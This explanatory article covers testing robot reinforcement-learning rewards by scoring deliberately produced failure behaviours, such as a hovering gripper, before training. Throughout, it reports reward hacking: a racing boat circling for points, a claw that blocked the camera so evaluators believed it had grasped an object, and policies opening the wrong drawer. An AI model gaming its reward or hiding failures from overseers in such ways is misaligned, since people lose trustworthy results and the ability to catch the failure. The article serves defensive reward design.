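# Testing a robot's reward with a known-bad behaviour before training

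## What a shortcut probe is and why a robot's reward needs one

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot acts, software scores what it did with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour so that the reward tends to go up. Engineers choose the reward to measure how well the robot does a task, but sometimes it doesn't measure the task well. A shortcut probe tests for one way this can happen. Before training, someone deliberately produces a behaviour that looks like success but fails the task, and checks how the reward scores it. If the behaviour scores as well as doing the task correctly, a robot trained on that reward may learn it.

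### The reward a robot learns from

Take a robot arm that has to grasp a small cube on a table and lift it. The arm's *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot currently senses into its next movement (strictly, into a probability for each possible movement). One attempt, from a freshly reset table to success or a time limit, is an *episode*. The reward software returns a number at each time step, and the sum of those numbers over the episode is the *return*. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, write it as

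$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ set to 1 the return is a plain sum. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, and nothing else about the task enters the calculation.

The *task outcome*, whether the cube really left the table, must be measured separately from the reward. *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, from the simulated robot manipulation benchmark ManiSkill, uses one function to check that the cube is close enough to its goal and that the robot has stopped moving, and another to compute the reward. A shortcut probe depends on this separation because without an independent check on the cube, nobody can show that the reward was wrong.

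Engineers can write the reward by hand, as a few lines of code that use distances and contacts. MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube* documents such a reward for almost the same task. Its approach term is $1.5 \times (1 - \tanh(d/0.1))$, where $d$ is the distance from the robot's hand to the cube. This term is largest when the hand is at the cube and falls to almost zero a few tens of centimetres away. A lifting term, with a much larger weight of 30, applies only while the cube is higher than 4 cm and the hand is within 5 cm of it.

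A reward for lifting a cube may also reward approaching it, because an untrained arm hardly ever lifts a cube by accident. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a robot given a signal only at the end must make many decisions before it gets any useful feedback, and that the problem grows with the length of the task. A *dense reward* addresses this by rewarding apparent progress at every step. A completion-only reward, usually called sparse, is given only when the task is done. The simulation toolkit robosuite offers both for opening a door. Its sparse reward is 1.0 for an open door and 0 otherwise, while its dense reward is a sum of smaller parts, the first of which gives up to 0.25 for bringing the arm near the handle.

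Hand-written reward code needs to know where the cube is. A simulator can supply the exact position, but in a real kitchen, as Zhang and colleagues observe, such quantities tend to be noisy or incomplete, and may be unavailable. Each new task also needs new code. A *learned visual reward* avoids both problems. It is a model that scores an execution from camera images and a written instruction. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave one such model, Robometer, eight frames from each execution and used its estimated probability of success at the last frame as the reward. Other models estimate progress frame by frame, which makes them dense rewards. The approach has spread quickly; *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey, covers 114 methods.

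An engineer can, at least in principle, find the error in a hand-written reward by reading its terms and asking what else would satisfy them. Nobody can check a learned visual reward this way, because the cues it responds to come from its training data. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that this data consists mostly of successful behaviour and so includes few of the failures the models need to score low. Scoring a known failure is close to the only way to find out whether a learned reward will give it a low score.

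### Reward hacking and the hovering gripper

*Reward hacking* means gaining high reward without achieving the intended task outcome. The best-known early example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which people normally try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes training a reinforcement learning system on the game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for finishing the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. The trained system instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to the moment they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way down the track, it scored on average 20 percent more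 than human players.

The learning worked correctly here. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) dislike the term "reward hacking" because it blames the learner for correctly optimising an objective that somebody else got wrong. Their complaint is fair, and if the fault is in the reward, an engineer can look for it there without a trained policy.

A *shortcut* is a behaviour that earns reward by triggering a cue of success without achieving the task's outcome. In the boat race, the cue was hitting targets. Robots have found shortcuts too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case of a claw that moved between the camera and an object, so that it looked to the people judging it as if it had grasped the object.

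For the cube, the obvious cue is nearness. A gripper could come down beside the cube, stop just short of it, perhaps close its fingers on air, and stay there until time runs out without ever moving the cube. A reward with an approach term gives this behaviour credit at every step of the hover. If the fingers are closed, the final frames given to a learned visual reward can look much like a grasp from an unlucky camera angle. Only a completion-only reward that uses the cube's true height is sure to give the behaviour no credit. A similar problem appears in *RDA* (2026), where an automated diagnosis attributed a failed plug insertion to a dense reward that levelled off near the socket and so encouraged the policy to hover there.

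Whether hovering earns more than lifting depends on the reward's weights, the discount factor and when the episode ends, so it is hard to tell just from reading the formula.

### The probe in four steps

1. Choose a behaviour that fails the task but shows a cue the reward may be responding to. Here that is a gripper hovering beside the cube.
2. Produce it. Script the arm to descend and stay put, record the episode in the same form in which the reward will receive episodes during training, and confirm from the cube's measured height that the lift failed.
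3. Score it with the reward under test, next to some *control trajectories*: a real lift, an honest attempt that got partway, an arm that does nothing.
4. Compare the scores. If the hovering arm matches or beats the real lift, hold back training, repair the reward and run the test again.

The confirmation in step two is needed because an attempt meant to fail can succeed. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes using a language model as an attacker that writes wrong solutions to programming tasks, to see whether the tests would accept them. When the attacker had no access to the reference solution, 28 of the 91 "exploits" that passed the tests were the reference solution. An auditor who trusted the attacker's label would have counted 28 faults that did not exist. Similarly, a scripted gripper that is meant to fail might accidentally pinch the cube and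 lift it, and then a high score is correct.

Step three includes an honest failed attempt because a robot mostly fails at the start of training. Luo and colleagues found that training can make a bad behaviour more common even when real successes score slightly higher, as long as the bad behaviour scores well above the clumsy failures that make up most of the robot's attempts. An engineer who compares the hovering gripper only with a perfect lift can miss this.

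A wrong ordering in step four shows that the reward has a flaw, whichever learning algorithm is used afterwards. Knox and colleagues argue that this holds for any pair of trajectories, though one wrongly ordered pair does not by itself show how serious the flaw is. The severity depends on how much worse the higher-scoring behaviour is. Here the difference is large, because a gripper parked beside a cube is clearly worse than a lifted cube to anyone who wanted the cube lifted. A correct ordering shows only that the reward does not favour this shortcut in the form the engineer built.

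### Why test before training

The usual alternative to testing a reward before training is to train a policy, watch what it does and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right. Knox and colleagues asked autonomous driving researchers how they had arrived at their published rewards, and all eight teams that described their process had used roughly this method.

Training on a reward takes a lot of robot time. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, a single training run took 5,040 executions, while checking a reward beforehand took between 120 and 512, or roughly 2 to 10 percent as many. Their check scores failures that the *initial policy* (the robot's behaviour before training on the reward in question) happens to produce, so it is not quite a shortcut probe. A probe built on purpose could need even fewer executions, because nobody has to wait for the failure to occur. The test saves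 robot time only when it finds a problem. A reward that passes still has to go through training, so the test slightly increases the total number of executions.

Training a robot to test its reward takes many executions, and a fault can still be hard to see afterwards. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers, with Robometer as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of episodes in which the arm failed the task and opened a different drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have thought the reward was working.

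A trained policy's behaviour also doesn't show whether the reward is at fault. A policy might hover because the reward scores hovering highly, because the learning algorithm got stuck, or because training stopped too soon. To establish that the reward was responsible, Luo and colleagues had to train again from the same starting point, with the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward, and compare the results. Their main comparison on the drawer task began with five runs on each reward, or about 50,000 training executions. A shortcut probe involves no learning algorithm, so a bad score can only come from the reward or from a mistake in the test.

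Testing early matters even more on physical hardware. Tian and colleagues note that wall-clock time and the safety of the equipment limit how much robot experience anyone can collect, especially of failures. A scripted hover takes a minute on a real arm and carries very little risk.

### Related tests and other names

"Shortcut probe" is not a standard term, but the idea is used under several other names. It is unrelated to the "probe" of interpretability research, which is a small model that extracts information from a neural network's internal activations.

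The method most similar to the shortcut probe is the *sanity check* of Knox and colleagues. They took published rewards for self-driving cars and calculated the return for two imaginary drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards for which they could do the calculation gave the crash the higher return. The check required no driving or policy training. It is the four-step probe with step two done on paper, which works when the reward is a formula over a few known quantities but fails when the reward needs images as input.

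In Sun and colleagues' system, a language model writes reward code for robot manipulation tasks. After each revision, the system scores stored successes and failures with the new code. If too many failures outrank successes, it automatically skips training and sends the code back for another revision. However, the stored failures come from earlier training, so the first version of the reward is always used for training without this test, and later versions are tested only against mistakes that earlier policies happened to make. A deliberately built failure can test the first version too, and it can represent a mistake no earlier policy has made, but somebody has to think of it.

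For learned visual rewards, Liang and colleagues built *contrast suites*, sets of real robot videos where a usual sign of success does not reliably indicate success. One suite collects motion without its intended effect, such as the hovering gripper. The others cover broken constraints (such as a wrong destination), results that the robot achieves and then loses, and camera views that do not show the decisive moment. A contrast suite is a reusable test for many reward models, whereas a shortcut probe tests one reward on one task, with the camera and robot that training will use.

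*Stress test* is a looser name for any deliberate attempt to make a system fail, which can include an automated search for weaknesses. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to look for weaknesses in a fixed reward model while a second learned to spot the exploits. The developers of the MiMo-V2.6 language models likewise had agents look for hacks in their training environments before training began. They kept auditing afterwards because a policy that changes during training may discover shortcuts that the earlier screening missed (*MiMo-V2.6*, 2026).

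## Choosing the bad behaviour to test

An engineer can find bad behaviours to test faster by going through the reward one term at a time than by waiting for examples to turn up. In the robot recordings that Liang and colleagues labelled, the great majority of setbacks ended a failed attempt or followed a drop or a failed release. The rest were the failures that look most like success, namely wrong destinations, actions without effect, and results that the robot achieved and then lost.

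### From reward terms to candidate shortcuts

1. Write down what must be true for the task to count as done, without looking at the reward. For grasp-and-lift, the gripper must hold the named cube, the whole cube must be off the table, it must stay up until the episode ends, and the grip must be one that a real arm could use.
2. List every term in the reward, or every visible cue if the reward is a learned model. Note whether the robot collects each one at every step or only once, and under what conditions.
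3. For each term, describe the cheapest behaviour that satisfies it. "Cheapest" means the fewest and least precise movements. One way to find it is to start from a real success and take parts away until the term would no longer give credit.
4. Compare that behaviour with the list from step 1 and name the condition it leaves out. If it leaves nothing out, cross the term off.
5. Pick a measurement that would expose the missing condition without relying on the cue itself.

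Step 1 takes more care than it seems to, because conditions differ in how long they have to hold. In the labelling scheme of Liang and colleagues, a placement that must last loses its credit if something undoes it, while an action the robot only had to perform keeps its credit afterwards. An engineer who writes only "cube lifted" has not specified whether a lifted cube still counts after it falls.

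*HANDFUL* (2026), on a robot hand that grasps a block and then does something else with it, has a reward that suits steps 2 to 4. Its three main grasping terms are

$$r_{\text{reach}} = 1 - \tanh(\lambda_r d_r)$$

$$r_{\text{grasp}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \mathbf{1}(d_i < \alpha_g)$$

$$r_{\text{lift}} = 1 - \tanh(\lambda_l d_l)$$

The reach term has the same form as MotrixLab's approach term, with $d_r$ the distance from the palm to the block. The grasp term is the fraction of the hand-to-block distances $d_i$ in a set $M$ that are below a threshold $\alpha_g$. The lift term grows as the block approaches its goal, and the two $\lambda$s are scaling constants. The easiest way to satisfy the reach term is to hold the palm over the block. For the grasp term, the hand can put its fingers around the block without squeezing. The lift term doesn't depend on the hand, so pushing the block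 along the table to a spot below the goal might earn part of it. *HANDFUL* has a separate, stricter success check, which requires the block to be within 3 cm of the goal while the hand is grasping it.

These are candidates worked out on paper. The full reward has four more terms, and any of them could keep a candidate from scoring well. Conditions attached to a term can do the same. For instance, MotrixLab's lifting term requires the hand to stay close to the cube, so batting the cube into the air earns no lifting reward once the hand is too far away.

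Some terms reward a command instead of a result. *Swooper* (2026) trains a small flying robot to grab objects with a simple gripper. One of its several reward terms encourages the policy to command the gripper open on approach and closed from the grasping point onwards. A policy can satisfy that term by closing the gripper without catching the object. However, *Swooper* counts a trial as a success only if the robot grasps the object and carries it to the end point.

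Penalties belong on the list too, because doing nothing is often the easiest way to avoid one. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), from ByteDance Seed, describes this problem in a robot hand that has to rotate a cube between its fingers. With a reward that favoured a small rotation error, the policy could learn to hold the cube still, because moving it risked a penalty for letting it drift. The developers combined rotation and drift in one reward and added a large bonus for reaching each target orientation.

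A learned visual reward has no terms to read, so the engineer has to build the list from what usually appears on camera when the task succeeds. Liang and colleagues name motion, a completed manipulation, elapsed time, and a view that shows the outcome. The engineer then asks how each could appear in a recording of a failure. Unlike a list made from reward code, which covers every term in the code, this list is a set of guesses about what the model rewards.

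For grasp-and-lift, the procedure gives something like this:

| Cue | Shortcut | Missing condition | Measurement that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand close to the cube | Hover beside it | Contact | Contact force between fingers and cube |
| Gripper closed at the right place | Close on air next to the cube | Cube between the fingers | Gap left between the closed fingers |
| Fingers touching the cube | Rest them on its sides without squeezing | A grip that can carry the cube | Whether the cube follows when the hand rises |
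| A tracked point on the cube is high enough | Tip the cube or turn it over | The whole cube off the table | Height of the cube's lowest corner |
| Arm rises after the gripper closes | Raise an empty hand | Effect on the cube | Change in the cube's height |
| A cube in the air | Lift a different cube | The named object | Position of every object, not only the target |
| Cube crosses the lifting height | Lift it, drop it, lift it again | Cube still up at the end | Height at the last step, and how often the bonus was collected |
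| Gripper overlaps the cube in the image | Hold the gripper between camera and cube | A real grasp behind the overlap | Second camera, or the simulator's cube position |
| Cube rises in simulation | Use a grip that works only with the simulator's friction | A grip that works on a real arm | Repeat with lower friction, or on hardware |

Several rows can describe one execution. For example, a gripper that closes on air beside the cube and then rises satisfies three cues at once. If the reward adds its terms together, this behaviour may earn more than any single shortcut.

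### Nearness, contact and motion

One bad behaviour to test is a gripper that hovers near the object without touching it. The robot gets a reward for being close at every step, so it can reliably collect reward by staying put. Moving on is better only if it finds the next, larger reward.

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) shows how this can stall learning. A simulated arm had to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. At each step it could earn 0.125 if its fingers were in a box around the first brick, 0.25 if that brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1.0 if the bricks were stacked. When every episode started with both bricks on the table, rewarding the arm for reaching the first brick made it learn to grasp much sooner, but learning then stopped at grasping. The arm learned the full task only after the researchers also rewarded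 it for bringing the held brick closer to the other one.

Contact without a stable grasp means that the fingers are in the right place but the grip is unsuitable for the task. The brick researchers saw a mild form of this when their reaching and grasping rewards led to a grasp that was useless for stacking. In their best-known failure, they treated a brick 3 cm above the table as proof that the arm was holding it. One version of the reward measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it.

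The centre of a cube with 4 cm sides is 2 cm above the table at rest and about 3.5 cm above it when the cube is balanced on a corner, so tipping the cube can't meet a 4 cm threshold on the centre. But if the code tracks a point on the underside, turning the cube over raises that point from 0 to 4 cm, which clears a 3 cm threshold with the cube still on the table. For any height term, an engineer should ask which point it measures and how high that point can get without the robot lifting the object.

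Motion without effect means that the robot makes the movements of the task but nothing changes. Liang and colleagues' examples include wiping with an empty gripper and pressing a switch that doesn't flip. In ordinary recordings of success, the movement and its effect occur together, so training on them does little to teach a model to tell the two apart. A hand-written reward with access to the cube's position is less likely to reward motion without effect, unless it has a term for the arm's own movement.

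### Wrong objects and credit that lasts too long

A robot can also perform the requested action on an object that the instruction did not name, which is a *wrong-object failure*. Moving an object to the wrong destination is a similar mistake. The robot still approaches, grasps and lifts an object, so a reward that detects lifting but doesn't check it against the instruction won't penalise the failure.

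Opening the wrong drawer is a clear example from Luo and colleagues (2026). Before any training on the reward, Robometer gave executions that opened the wrong drawer an average score of 0.61, close to the 0.64 for successes, while the average over all 512 executions was 0.32. For a block-stacking task, they used a scene with a decoy in a near-red colour. A good wrong-object test likewise uses a decoy that resembles the target in whatever the instruction mentions, because a blue ball is too easy to tell apart from a red cube.

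To expose the failure, the engineer has to track objects the task doesn't mention. One of Luo and colleagues' comparison rewards dropped to zero if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. A threshold that strict would also give zero to an arm that lifts the right cube but brushes its neighbour, so a "wrong object" label must also depend on what happened to the target.

Some rewards keep giving credit for a condition that no longer holds. In one of Liang and colleagues' recordings, a robot putting books back knocked over the shelf after 19.6 seconds, which undid all its progress. *Swooper* rewards each phase of a flight only at the step when the robot completes it. This keeps the robot from earning the reward again by lingering, but a one-time reward does not by itself take the credit back if the object falls later. For grasp-and-lift, the candidate behaviour for testing this problem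 is to lift the cube past the threshold and let go.

Other rewards let the robot undo a result and earn the credit again. The classic case is the simulated bicycle in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which a learning system had to keep upright and ride to a goal. As the story is usually told, an early version of the reward gave credit for riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away, and the system learned to ride in circles.

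A little algebra shows why. Let $d_t$ be the distance to the goal at step $t$. If the reward is the change in distance, $d_{t-1} - d_t$, then a full circle earns

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (d_{t-1} - d_t) = d_0 - d_T = 0$$

because the bicycle ends where it began. If the reward ignores movement away from the goal, it becomes $\max(0,\, d_{t-1} - d_t)$. Every step on the approaching half of the circle now adds something and no step subtracts anything, so each lap makes a profit. (Both sums leave out discounting.) A gripper under the same kind of reward could earn credit by moving towards the cube and backing away, over and over.

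Whether a robot can collect credit repeatedly depends on the environment as well as the reward formula. *AI Finds A Way* makes this point about the racing boat, whose circling worked only because the targets reappeared. It also describes players trained in the strategy game StarCraft II with a reward for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that recharged. The players let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of finishing the units off. Similarly, a robot that drops a cube back on the table can lift it again.

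### Hidden failures and simulator physics

If the people or the model judging the robot see only a picture, the robot can earn credit by changing the picture. The claw that moved between the camera and the object is the standard example. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the hand-written reward with one learned from people. A person watched two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers then fitted a reward $\hat{r}$ so that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 was

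$$\hat{P}[1 \succ 2] = \frac{\exp \sum \hat{r}_1}{\exp \sum \hat{r}_1 + \exp \sum \hat{r}_2}$$

where each sum adds up the predicted reward over one clip.

This formula doesn't include the object's true position. Suppose one clip shows a real grasp, the other shows a claw that only blocks the view of the object, and the person can't tell them apart. If the person marks the clips as equally good, the best fit to that answer gives both clips the same total reward, so the learned reward reflects the person's perceptual errors as well as their preferences.

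According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers dealt with the claw by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the evaluators to judge depth. This changed what the evaluators saw without changing how the reward was learned. It also suggests building the probe by placing the gripper on the line from the camera to the cube, well in front of the cube, and recording the scene from the side as well.

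A policy can end up in such a position by accident. Over a third of the single camera views that Liang and colleagues labelled did not show enough to judge the task fully. If the robot's arm often covers the cube during normal work, it can hide a failure, and training can then make hidden failures more common.

Exploiting simulator physics differs from the other kinds because the reward may be correct about what it measures, as when the cube does rise in the simulation. *AI Finds A Way* separates flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment, which generally need a change to the environment. Its example is a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use them. The game ran on MuJoCo, the physics software that the brick-stacking researchers also used.

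*Closing the Reality Gap* identifies unrealistic friction as the typical weakness in simulated grasping. Policies that learn to pick objects up from a table in simulation may settle on a precarious two-finger pinch that holds only because the simulated friction is too high, and that fails badly on a real hand. ByteDance Seed instead turned the simulated hand palm-up and dropped objects into it, so the policy had to learn to catch and enclose them.

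A reward may also fail to penalise a simulated hand for passing into solid objects, which a real hand can't do. The reward in *DexRepNet++* (2026), for a robot hand with several fingers, includes a penalty for penetrating the object or the table. A reward without that penalty is worth testing with a hand whose fingertips have sunk into a cube.

For these candidates, a simulator's success check uses the same faulty physics as the reward, so both will register a lift. The engineer needs independent evidence to label the behaviour, such as the depth of the overlap, a repeat with lower friction, or a trial on a real arm.

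### Ranking the candidates

The table for a single cube already has nine rows, most with several variants. An engineer with time to test only a few should consider how much reward each shortcut would earn, how easily the robot would find it, and how much harm it would do.

If the reward is hand-written, the total reward for a bad behaviour is quick to calculate. The brick rewards used 150-step episodes. Ignoring discounting and assuming the arm is in position from the first step, hovering in the box around the brick earns $150 \times 0.125 = 18.75$, and lifting the brick and holding it earns $150 \times 0.25 = 37.5$. In the version that also rewarded bringing the held brick closer to the other one, holding it at the stacking spot without finishing earned up to 0.5 a step, or 75 an episode. A policy that stacked reliably averaged more than 100. Based on total reward alone, the first bad behaviour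 to test is holding the brick at the stacking spot without finishing.

None of these beats a real stack, but that doesn't make them harmless. One of the failures in the brick experiments was an arm that wouldn't stack because it would stop receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With the weights above, giving up 0.25 a step for $k$ steps in order to earn 1.0 a step for the next $m$ steps is worthwhile whenever

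$$m > 0.25\,(k + m), \quad \text{that is,} \quad m > k/3$$

so even a fairly brief stack would have repaid the loss. A learning robot still has to go through the worse steps before it can discover that. This is another reason to compare a shortcut with honest failed attempts as well as with success.

Ranking the behaviours by how easily the arm discovers them tends to reverse the order. An arm that moves at random will enter the box around a brick long before it holds one brick above another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack and both bricks started on the table, because random movement almost never produced a stack. Shortcuts appear early in training if they need few steps and little precision, or if they lie on the way to completing the real task.

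Which bad behaviours are easy to learn also depends on where training starts. *DexRepNet++* first teaches its grasping policy to imitate human demonstrations, then applies reinforcement learning. A policy prepared this way already reaches out and closes its hand, so testing for wrong objects and weak grips is more pressing than testing for hovering. Recordings of the initial policy, if any exist, are the best evidence of what to test, because the policy doesn't need to discover a shortcut it already takes.

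Harm depends on what the behaviour does and how soon someone would notice. A hovering gripper wastes time, but anyone in the room can see it. Putting the wrong bottle in a medicine cabinet is worse, and harder to notice because the cabinet still looks tidy. Camera shortcuts deserve extra weight because they hide the failure from the people who would otherwise catch it. Simulator exploits do too, because they may go unnoticed until the robot runs on expensive hardware.

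A sensible approach is to drop candidates that would clearly earn little reward, then test the rest in order of how easily the robot would find them, moving any dangerous ones to the front however unlikely they seem. Multiplying rough guesses about reward, ease and harm into a single score would give a false sense of precision. With a learned visual reward, no one knows how much reward a behaviour earns until someone scores it, so the initial selection has to rest on ease and harm.

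Under this rule, if an arm learns from scratch on a hand-written reward with a single cube on the table, the hover should be tested first, then the closed but empty gripper, then the tipped cube. If the arm can already grasp, works on a cluttered table and gets its reward from one camera, the wrong cube and the hidden cube should be tested first, and the hover can be tested later.

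## Producing the behaviour, its controls and a pass criterion

Before recording anything, the engineer should write down where the gripper will stop and how long it will stay there, because both choices change the score. Two engineers asked to make a gripper "hover beside the cube" would probably build different tests. One might stop it above the cube for a second, and the other might hold it at the side for the whole episode.

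### Specifying the hover

For a cube with 4 cm sides, a workable specification is:

- The nearest part of the gripper stays 2 cm from the nearest face of the cube, give or take half a centimetre.
- The gripper has no contact with the cube that could carry its weight.
- The gripper arrives within the first fifth of the episode and stays until the last step.
- The fingers stay open. Closing them on air makes a separate probe with its own trials.
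- The cube's starting position, the side from which the gripper approaches and the random seed change from trial to trial. The camera moves only as much as it will during training.

The engineer has to measure the gap from the cube's surface, because a point 2 cm from the centre of this cube is already on its face. A reward may use another distance, so the engineer should also log the one it uses. For example, if MotrixLab's approach term measures to the centre, it gives 1.20 per step at 2 cm from the centre and 0.93 at 4 cm.

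A 2 cm gap rules out contact, but a scripted arm can overshoot and brush the cube. Whether that spoils the trial depends on the force. Two fingers pressing on opposite faces with force $N$ each can hold up a cube of mass $m$ only if

$$2\mu N \geq mg$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 50 g cube and $\mu = 0.5$, each finger needs about half a newton. A much lighter touch leaves the cube on the table, although the engineer should discard the trial if the cube moved.

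The starting positions should come from the range that training will use, because a high score for the bad behaviour in a position the robot never meets does little harm. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained real arms using a reward from a model that estimates progress from video. For the task of picking up a can, the researchers placed the can near the centre of a 20 cm workspace with small random offsets. A hover test for that task should use the same offsets.

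### What counts as a stable grasp

Grasps that look plausible often fail to hold the object. In *Correcting Persistent Failures in Point-Cloud Grasping Policies using Human Demonstrations*, Krishnan, Rengarajan and colleagues (2026) tested the top-ranked grasps of Contact-GraspNet, a model that ranks grasps by learned plausibility. In simulation, these grasps lifted unfamiliar objects only about half the time. The researchers therefore defined success by a physical test in which a simulated hand settles, moves in, closes, lifts and holds. The grasp succeeds only if the object rises at least 5 cm with the fingers in contact. Their training reward also gave credit for touching the object and for placing the fingers near its surface, but neither counted as success.

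For the cube, a similar test has three conditions:

1. Both fingers press on the cube at the same time, from opposite sides.
2. When the gripper rises, the cube rises with it and slips less than 5 mm between the fingers.
3. The cube's lowest corner gets at least 5 cm above the table and stays there until the episode ends, for at least two seconds.

The first condition excludes a cube balanced on one finger, the second excludes a cube that the arm has flicked upwards, and the third excludes a grip that slips. Using the same numbers for every recording matters more than their exact values.

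Researchers disagree about the third condition. Schroeder and colleagues count an episode as a success if the robot meets the task's condition at any step, so an arm that lifts the cube briefly and then drops it has succeeded. An engineer who wants the cube to stay up, but borrows recordings labelled by this looser rule, would include failures among the successes.

A grip can also succeed once by luck. When people suggested grasp points for difficult objects, Krishnan and colleagues first looked for an approach angle that lifted the object, then repeated that grasp four times with execution errors of 1 cm and 5 degrees. They kept the grasp only if at least two repeats worked. The same check is useful for the successful lifts that the engineer will compare with the hover.

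The tester needs to confirm that the hover fails, for example by stopping the recording, then raising the hand with the fingers held as they are and checking whether the cube comes with it. The reward is computed only from the recording, so the lift can't affect the score.

The label should come from measurements the reward does not use. Luo and colleagues labelled their executions from the simulator's joint and contact states, which the visual reward models never received. In the drawer task, they counted an execution as a success if the robot opened the middle drawer at least 54 mm. If it did not, but it opened the already partly open upper drawer more than 20 mm further, they labelled the execution a wrong-object failure.

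If a hand-written reward already uses the cube's position, the engineer should check contact forces and the height of the lowest corner with separate code, because a mistake in a shared position measurement would corrupt both the reward and the label. On a real arm, a second camera can show the gap, and a small scale under the cube can confirm that the table carries the cube's full weight throughout the hover.

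Liang and colleagues label separately whether a condition holds and whether a camera view shows enough to judge it. When no view shows enough to judge an effect, they leave it out of the scoring. Separate labels also help with a probe. If a side camera shows the gap but the reward's own camera does not, a high score may come from missing evidence, and a better camera position may fix it.

### Scripts, human operators and perturbed demonstrations

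The simplest way to produce a hover is to script the arm to move to a point 2 cm from the cube and stay there. Anyone can rerun the script with new positions and seeds. The same script can produce a matching success if the arm then descends and closes its fingers.

The drawback is that a scripted arm moves smoothly and then stands perfectly still, while a half-trained policy tends to jitter. A learned visual reward might give the unnatural stillness a low score but a jittery hover a high one. Adding random movements helps, but they have to be small, because the 1 cm error that Krishnan and colleagues used would take up half the gap.

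A person steering the arm can produce failures that are awkward to script, such as fingers resting on the cube at an odd angle. But people hesitate and correct themselves, and an operator who knows the purpose of the test may exaggerate for the camera. The operator's time also limits the number of recordings. Krishnan and colleagues had one demonstrator, who wore a virtual-reality headset and picked up virtual objects by hand, making 113 attempts in 32 minutes, or one every 17 seconds. Steering a real arm would probably take longer.

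Perturbed demonstrations start from a success and spoil it. Schroeder and colleagues did this in simulation to give their reward model examples of failure. They chose moments throughout an expert demonstration and, from each one, made the robot perform a series of random actions. The trajectory then either ended or recovered by moving in small steps from the disturbed state $s_{\text{dev}}$ to a later state $s_{\text{exp}}$ of the expert demonstration:

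$$s_k = (1-\alpha_k)\, s_{\text{dev}} + \alpha_k\, s_{\text{exp}}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{k}{n}$$

Here $k$ indexes the recovery steps and $n$ is the total number of steps. For picking tasks, the researchers used equal numbers of trajectories at four levels: failing to approach the object, approaching it, touching it without getting a stable grasp, and picking it up.

Random actions produce clumsy failures much like early training attempts, but rarely a steady hover. To produce a hover, an engineer can take a successful demonstration and, from just before the fingers close, replace the remaining actions with a command to stay put. The recovery formula can introduce another artefact. If the state includes the cube's position, blending a state where the cube is on the table with one where it is in the hand makes the cube glide through the air, so trajectories that end after the disturbance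 are safer for a probe.

The progress labels in these simulated trajectories can't confirm that a hover failed. Schroeder and colleagues combine the distance between gripper and object, $d^{\text{hand}}_t$, with the distance between object and goal, $d^{\text{goal}}_t$, and rescale the result:

$$y_t = (1-\beta)\, d^{\text{hand}}_t + \beta\, d^{\text{goal}}_t, \qquad v_t = \frac{\max(y) - y_t}{\max(y) - \min(y)}$$

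The weight $\beta$, between 0 and 1, depends on the task. When $\beta$ is below 1, a gripper that moves towards the cube makes progress by this measure without touching it. That is reasonable for a dense reward, but such progress is not evidence of a grasp. Anyone using the formula should take the largest and smallest $y$ from a complete success, because if both come from a failed trajectory, the best moment of that trajectory gets a progress of 1.

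### Edited video, changed instructions and real failures

Schroeder and colleagues had no simulator in which to try new actions for real videos, so they played parts of expert videos backwards. They replaced the $w$ frames after a chosen frame $q$ with the $w$ frames ending at $q$, in reverse order. In a 100-frame video with $q = 60$ and $w = 20$, for example, the edited version runs normally to frame 60 and then plays backwards to frame 41. Each frame keeps the progress label from its place in the original, $(t-1)/(T-1)$ for frame $t$ of $T$, so the label falls from 0.60 to 0.40.

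Reversing a video takes little effort, but the resulting motion can be physically wrong. Liang and colleagues point out that a real setback, such as a dropped object, unfolds forwards in time. A lift played backwards looks like a careful lowering rather than a drop. If the video resumes at frame 80 after returning to frame 41, it also contains a jump that no robot could make. Reversing an approach makes the gripper back away, so it can't produce a hover. Schroeder and colleagues found that a model trained with reversed videos but no authentic failures was easier to exploit by hovering. Repeating one frame from just before a grasp imitates a hover, but the frozen picture lacks the camera noise of a real recording.

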